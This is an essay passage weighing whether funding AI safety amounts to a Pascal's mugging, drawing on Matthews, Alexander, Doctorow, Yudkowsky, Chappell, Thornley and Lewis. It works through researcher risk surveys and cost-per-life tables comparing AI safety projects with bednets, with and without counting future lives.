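Matthews also objected that people invent the probabilities. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes the passage at length in his reply, *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). In Matthews's example, a $1,000 donation to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety group that Yudkowsky co-founded, might reduce the chance of disaster by 10⁻¹⁷, which would save 10³⁵ lives, or by about 10⁻⁶⁶, which would save less than a trillionth of a life. Matthews doubted that anyone understands AI well enough to say which figure is closer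 to the truth.

The writer Cory Doctorow made a different objection in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (Pluralistic, 2026), after he appeared on a panel with Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning. Bengio expects AI to become superhuman, and argued several times that the mere possibility of disaster made it irresponsible not to act. Doctorow compared this to Pascal's wager and asked, "how do you know when you've lost?" He wrote that people had already spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to create a godlike AI, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted another $2 trillion to $3 trillion. Doctorow's point was that if that also failed, enthusiasts could always ask for more.

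This is a fair question for investors, but the trillions went towards building AI, whereas Bengio wants to make it safe. If the money produces nothing powerful, the danger Bengio fears will not arise. A version of the question also applies to safety work, because ten years without a disaster could mean that the work succeeded, that humanity was lucky, or that there was never any danger. Safety researchers can partly answer it by saying in advance what their methods should achieve and dropping those that fail.

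Doctorow's main disagreement with Bengio is about whether the danger exists. He doesn't think that AI is intelligent or that current techniques will make it so, and he worries more about layoffs, a stock market crash and the power of corporations. His doubts don't depend on how many people are at stake. AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which forecasters had thought very unlikely, is some evidence against his view of current techniques.

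Bengio wants an international effort to build open, transparent AI as a public good, and Doctorow wants similar public projects to replace the software of large American technology companies. Doctorow ended by proposing that they work on the software projects first, and promised to help with AI afterwards if it still looked dangerous. Someone who thinks the danger is remote loses little by agreeing to this, but waiting may not be an option for someone who thinks it could arrive within a few years.

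### How many zeros can a sceptic add?

Alexander thought that Matthews did not grasp how small 10⁻⁶⁶ is. As an illustration, he imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado lifts him into the air. A meteorite hits him, terrorists blow up the building he lands on, and a newspaper falls on his body. The newspaper reports that the 2016 presidential election, between Trump and Sanders, was a tie, and that the researcher has won the lottery for the second time in a row. Alexander multiplied rough probabilities for these events and got 10⁻⁶⁵. Anyone who gives a donation a 10⁻⁶⁶ chance of preventing disaster must therefore think this series of events is ten times as likely to prevent it.

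Alexander concluded that nothing ever has a probability as low as 10⁻⁶⁶. That is too strong, since any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸. But people rarely have grounds to assign a probability that low to an event that they can describe in advance and that doesn't require a long series of coincidences.

He compared his method to a career calculation by the advice group 80,000 Hours, which estimated that an average doctor adds about 4 years of healthy life a year by treating patients, and could add about 300 by donating $15,000 to the best charities. The first figure would have to be 75 times too low to change the comparison. Rough estimates can be enough to answer a question if every plausible estimate leads to the same conclusion.

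Matthews's example doesn't quite have this property, because a sceptic can also doubt the 10⁵² lives. At Greaves and MacAskill's figure of about $4,000 per life, $1,000 spent on bednets saves a quarter of a life. The table shows how much a $1,000 donation to AI safety would have to reduce the chance of extinction to match that.

| Lives at stake | Reduction in risk that saves a quarter of a life |
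|---|---|
| 10⁵² future lives | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵³ |
| 10¹⁴ future lives | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 8 billion people now alive | 3 × 10⁻¹¹, or about 1 in 32 billion |

A sceptic who accepts the largest figure needs one of Alexander's absurd numbers to reject the donation, but one who counts only living people can reject it by putting the reduction in risk at one in 100 billion, which is small but not obviously absurd for a single donation. Alexander is right that people shouldn't add zeros until they get the answer they want. But a sceptic can doubt 10⁵² without doing that, because the number depends on space travel and digital minds.

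Matthews was also criticising an argument that MIRI, the charity he had picked, had disowned years earlier. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* makes this point, while agreeing that he was right to recognise the argument as Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky says he doesn't believe in multiplying tiny probabilities by huge impacts. He thinks that if a plan has only a tiny chance of affecting the world's fate, there should be another with a larger chance of an equally large effect. Bostrom's billionths can still be used to answer someone who thinks safety work will almost certainly fail, but they can lead readers to assume that supporters of safety work think so too.

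In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky regrets coining the term "Pascal's mugging" because people began to apply it to any charity with high stakes, whatever its chance of success. He argues that Pascal's wager fails because its probability is low, and that high stakes don't make a probability low. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* adds that people tend to call an argument a Pascal's wager only when its conclusion would require them to change their lives, even if the risk is as high as 10%. It argues that anyone who dismisses a risk above about 1 in 10,000 as a mugging should seriously reconsider.

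The physicist Isidor Rabi made a similar point when Fermi called a 10% chance of a nuclear chain reaction remote. Rabi replied that he would get excited if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a 10% chance of dying. Sceptics can also make up numbers. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky suspects that Fermi would have said 1% if he had foreseen Rabi's reply, and one in 10,000 if he had expected Rabi to object to 1%.

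One way to discount arguments about AI's stakes is to list every step that must happen before a disaster and multiply their probabilities. If there are five steps and each has a 50% chance, the chance that all five happen is about 3%. But if there are three independent routes to disaster like this one, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9%. Yudkowsky complains that people often list the steps and leave out the alternative routes. He tests any rule about large dangers by asking whether following it would doom a planet that really was in danger. A rule that treats every warning of extinction as a Pascal's mugging fails this test.

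### How likely do researchers think a catastrophe is?

Many AI researchers don't consider the danger remote. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, was 5%. People who work on AI safety often give higher figures, such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and some expect extinction within a decade.

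These answers are weak evidence about the true probability. Other researchers in the same survey estimated the chance that humans would cause such a disaster by failing to control AI, and their median answer was 10%. Since this is only one way AI could cause the disaster, it can't be more probable than the disaster itself. The wording evidently affected the answers. AI has also advanced a great deal since 2023, so researchers might answer differently now.

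Selection makes the safety researchers' answers hard to interpret. People who conclude that AI will probably kill everyone have a strong reason to work on preventing it, while people who conclude that it will only automate office work will probably do something else. If 10,000 people look into the question and the most worried 2% join the field, the average view within it will be alarming whatever the other 9,800 think. But a critic can't dismiss all concern this way, since the 2023 survey covered AI researchers in general.

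The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell tries to avoid relying on a precise estimate. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, he argues that superintelligent AI is possible in principle, and that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that people will build it within five years. He adds that we can't be confident humanity would survive it for long, and that even slow progress in AI could gradually disempower people. He concludes that a credible risk of this kind deserves urgent research and precautions.

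Chappell's 1% is the chance that the technology arrives, not that it kills everyone. If one in ten such arrivals led to extinction, the risk of extinction would be one in 1,000, and the expected death toll among people now alive would be 8 million. The argument doesn't depend on future generations or tiny probabilities, so a magnitude discount hardly affects it.

One commenter rejected the 1% figure, arguing that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the prior for each is far below 1%. He added that language models lack abilities such as recognising what they don't know and learning it efficiently. Chappell replied that the present decade is a more likely candidate than a random one, because superintelligence is more likely to arrive after rapid progress that surprised almost everyone than before any such progress. He thought it incredible to deny that a future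 historian would list ours among the 50 or 100 greatest periods of progress in computing.

Another participant offered a rough estimate. If there is a 25% chance of human-level AI in the next century, an even split gives each decade 2.5%, and someone who thinks the next decade is only a fifth as likely as average should still give it 0.5%. That is half Chappell's figure, for twice as many years, but the participant thought it was enough to worry about. A critic who considers the danger negligible needs to be very confident that current methods won't lead to human-level AI, and AI's progress in mathematics since 2022 makes that confidence hard to justify.

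A further objection is that nobody can check such estimates. If a decade passes without superintelligence, people who gave it a 2% chance and people who gave it one chance in 50,000 can all claim to have been right. The same commenter noted that far more people believe in Hinduism than believe human-level AI will arrive soon, so the number of believers can't establish a probability. Another replied that AI, unlike the supernatural, would not violate any known law of physics, and that many who expect it are experts in the field.

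These objections justify wide uncertainty, but not a very low probability. Giving equal weight to a 10% risk, a 1% risk and no risk still produces an average of about 3.7%. The commenter's stronger reply was that Chappell's conclusion doesn't follow even if the risk is real. Companies, universities and governments already work on AI safety, and the commenter thought that nobody could usefully study the dangers of a technology that didn't exist yet. The second point is weaker now that researchers can study the failures of very capable systems. But both points concern how much good extra work would do, which depends on more than the size of the risk.

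### The chance of making a difference

Critics call AI safety a mugging, and its defenders reply that it can't be, because the chance of doom is high. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in April 2026 that both sides had been discussing the wrong probability, the chance of doom rather than the chance that our efforts would prevent it. In his example, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet, and says this can't be a mugging because the chance of hell is 50%. You should still keep your wallet, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

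Whether to pay the mugger depends on the chance that paying him changes the result. Thornley thinks that people who work on AI safety have a large enough chance of changing the result, because almost anyone can reach a president or the head of an AI company through about four other people. But being able to reach someone doesn't show how much you can influence them. If each person has a one in 100 chance of persuading the next, a message has a one in 100 million chance of getting through four of them.

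Thornley's test can mislead when many people work together. Suppose ten million donors fund a project that has a 10% chance of preventing extinction. Each donor adds about one chance in 100 million, but it would be strange to call the project a mugging. Yudkowsky had earlier addressed this case in a note added to his essay on half-rationality. Because a small unit of effort in a large project always adds a small chance of success, he would call it Pascal's wager only if the whole project had a tiny chance. By this standard the stranger in the alley is still a mugger, because his scheme has no real chance of success however many people pay him.

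Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, has argued that people already take very small chances seriously. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and such a failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still practise for engine failures, and passengers are glad they do. Lewis suggests that nobody should dismiss a risk of one in a million or more as a Pascal's mugging, though he thinks a chance of 10⁻¹⁰ could reasonably count as one.

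Voting is another of his examples. Suppose that 100 million people live under a government, and that electing the better party would be worth $1,000 to each of them. If one vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding the election, it is worth $10,000 to the population. That chance is below Lewis's threshold, but few people think that voters are being fooled.

Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how people divide it up. Lewis estimates that crossing a road without looking both ways adds about an 8 in a million risk of serious injury. Someone who ignored risks below one in 10,000 would never look. Over 50 years of crossing one road a day, they would have about a 14% chance of serious injury. Maximising expected value avoids this problem, because dividing a project into smaller parts reduces the benefit and cost of each part by the same proportion.

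Millions of flights have shown how often aircraft engines fail, but AI safety has no comparable record. A reader of Lewis's argument suggested that a small probability is suspect only when little evidence supports it. Good data could justify an asteroid survey with one chance in a trillion of preventing extinction, but an invented number could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis agreed that such estimates deserve doubt, but preferred to lower them by a specific amount instead of ignoring them. If careful people think a safety project reduces risk by one in 10,000, a sceptic might divide that by 100 and still have one in a million.

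Safety work can also cause the disaster it is supposed to prevent. A reader of Thornley's argument noted that most people in the field think some respected projects increase the danger, though they disagree about which ones. A project might have a 3 in a million chance of preventing extinction and a 2 in a million chance of causing it, for a net benefit of 1 in a million. If the chance of causing it is really 4 in a million, the project instead increases the risk of extinction by 1 in a million.

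This weakens Alexander's reply to Matthews. A donation may have a believable chance of helping and a believable chance of hurting, while the difference between the two chances is extremely small. High stakes don't show that a project does more good than harm, so people need other evidence that it does. An AI company's safety test might provide some if it repeatedly finds dangerous behaviour that engineers then fix.

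Everyday acts usually lack such evidence, and the mugger in Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* takes advantage of this. He relies on the tiny but realistic chance that an ordinary action could affect humanity's future. If buying a stranger lunch had a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of setting off events that saved humanity, and ten quadrillion future lives were at stake, it would save 100 lives on average. But the lunch might also set off events that doomed humanity, and nobody knows which is more likely.

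Counting only living people also makes this mugger's offer worth very little, because a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of saving 8 billion people is worth less than one ten-thousandth of a life. A project with good evidence for a one in a million chance of saving the same people is worth 100 million times as much.

### Counting only people now alive

A project that reduces the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 expected lives among the 8 billion people now alive. Suppose, for example, that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that $10 billion of extra research would remove a hundredth of that risk. The research would lower the chance of extinction by one in 10,000, so each $100 million would lower it by one in a million on average. If the risk were 10% and the research removed a tenth of it, the same $100 million would save a hundred times as many expected lives.

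Whether the project is good value depends on its cost. Bednets again provide one standard, at $4,000 per life saved. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, governments in rich countries are typically willing to spend over $1 million to save a life. The table applies both standards to a project that costs $100 million.

| Reduction in extinction risk | Expected lives saved | Cost per life | Better than bednets? | Within a rich government's limit? |
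|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | $125 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | $12,500 | No | Yes |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | $1.25 million | No | Slightly over $1 million |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | $125 million | No | No |

At this cost, the project is as cost-effective as bednets if it reduces the risk by about one in 320,000, and it meets the government standard if it reduces the risk by one in 80 million. If the project costs $10 million and still reduces the risk by one in a million, the cost per life falls to $1,250, which is better than bednets. If it costs $1 billion, the cost per life rises to $125,000, so a government could justify the project, but a donor who wants to save the most lives should buy bednets.

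None of these verdicts depends on a vast future, and a leverage penalty gives little reason to change them if the one in a million estimate already accounts for how rarely such projects succeed. Someone who discounts the estimate again just because 8 billion is a large number would count the same doubt twice. They could reasonably discount the benefit for other reasons, such as that the research might duplicate work companies would do anyway, or that half of today's population might die of other causes before the catastrophe. Each of these could easily halve the benefit or reduce it further.

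The calculation therefore supports the conclusion that governments can have good reason to spend heavily on AI safety for the sake of people already alive, provided the money reduces the risk. It doesn't show that AI safety is the best use of every charitable dollar, and people who make that larger claim often also count future lives.

### Adding future lives

Newberry's estimate of 10¹⁴ future people on Earth is 12,500 times the number now alive. Without any discount, a one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk would save 100 million future lives in expectation.

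Suppose a full leverage penalty starts from a probability of one in a million for the 8 billion people now alive. The probability for 10¹⁴ future lives is then 12,500 times lower, and the project saves only 8,000 of them in expectation. The expected number would still be 8,000 if there were 10²⁴ future lives. A partial penalty might divide the probability by the square root of 12,500, or about 112, which raises the expected number of future lives saved to about 890,000.

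The table shows the cost per life for two $100 million projects, counting present and future lives together.

| Future lives and penalty | Project reduces risk by 1 in 1 million | Project reduces risk by 1 in 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No future lives | $12,500 | $125 million |
| Any large number, full penalty | $6,250 | $62.5 million |
| 10¹⁴, partial penalty | $110 | $1.1 million |
| 10¹⁴, no penalty | $1 | $10,000 |
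| 10²⁴, partial penalty | A tenth of a cent | $11 |
| 10²⁴, no penalty | Less than a millionth of a cent | Less than a thousandth of a cent |

With a full penalty, counting future lives can at most halve the cost per life, so the project in the middle column still costs more per life than bednets. With a partial penalty or none, it is far better than bednets. The project in the last column beats bednets only if there are about 10²⁴ future lives and the penalty is less than full. Matthews had this sort of project in mind, and he was right to resist it, because almost all of its value comes from a number that nobody can check.

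The full penalty also implies a surprisingly strong claim about the future. A project that prevents extinction saves both the people now alive and all their descendants. Someone who accepts the one-in-a-million chance that the project saves people now alive therefore can't reject it for later generations by saying that the project won't work. They have to doubt that those generations would exist even if humanity survived. For the expected number of future lives saved to be only 8,000, they would have to give a future of 10¹⁴ people a probability of about 1 in 12,500, and a future of 10²⁴ people a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁴.

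SSA and a high risk of extinction in later centuries can each support doubts like these, so defenders of AI safety can't simply cite a high risk to show that they aren't relying on Pascal's mugging. A high risk strengthens the case for protecting living people but, unless the danger is temporary, weakens the case from astronomical stakes.

Yudkowsky thought that applying his reasoning about leverage to real charities was probably a bad idea. Under his version of the penalty, the ordinary experience of someone living on Earth before humans settle space already offsets most of it. The full penalty is therefore close to the most sceptical position one can take without denying the evidence for the project itself.

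Moderate assumptions about later risk give much less reason for scepticism. If humanity stays on Earth with ten billion people per century and faces a 20% risk of extinction in every later century, it can expect about 40 billion more lives. The one-in-a-million project then saves 48,000 present and future lives in expectation, at about $2,100 each. If the later risk is 1% per century, the cost per life falls to about $100. Four more centuries of people on Earth are enough to make this AI safety project a better use of money than bednets.
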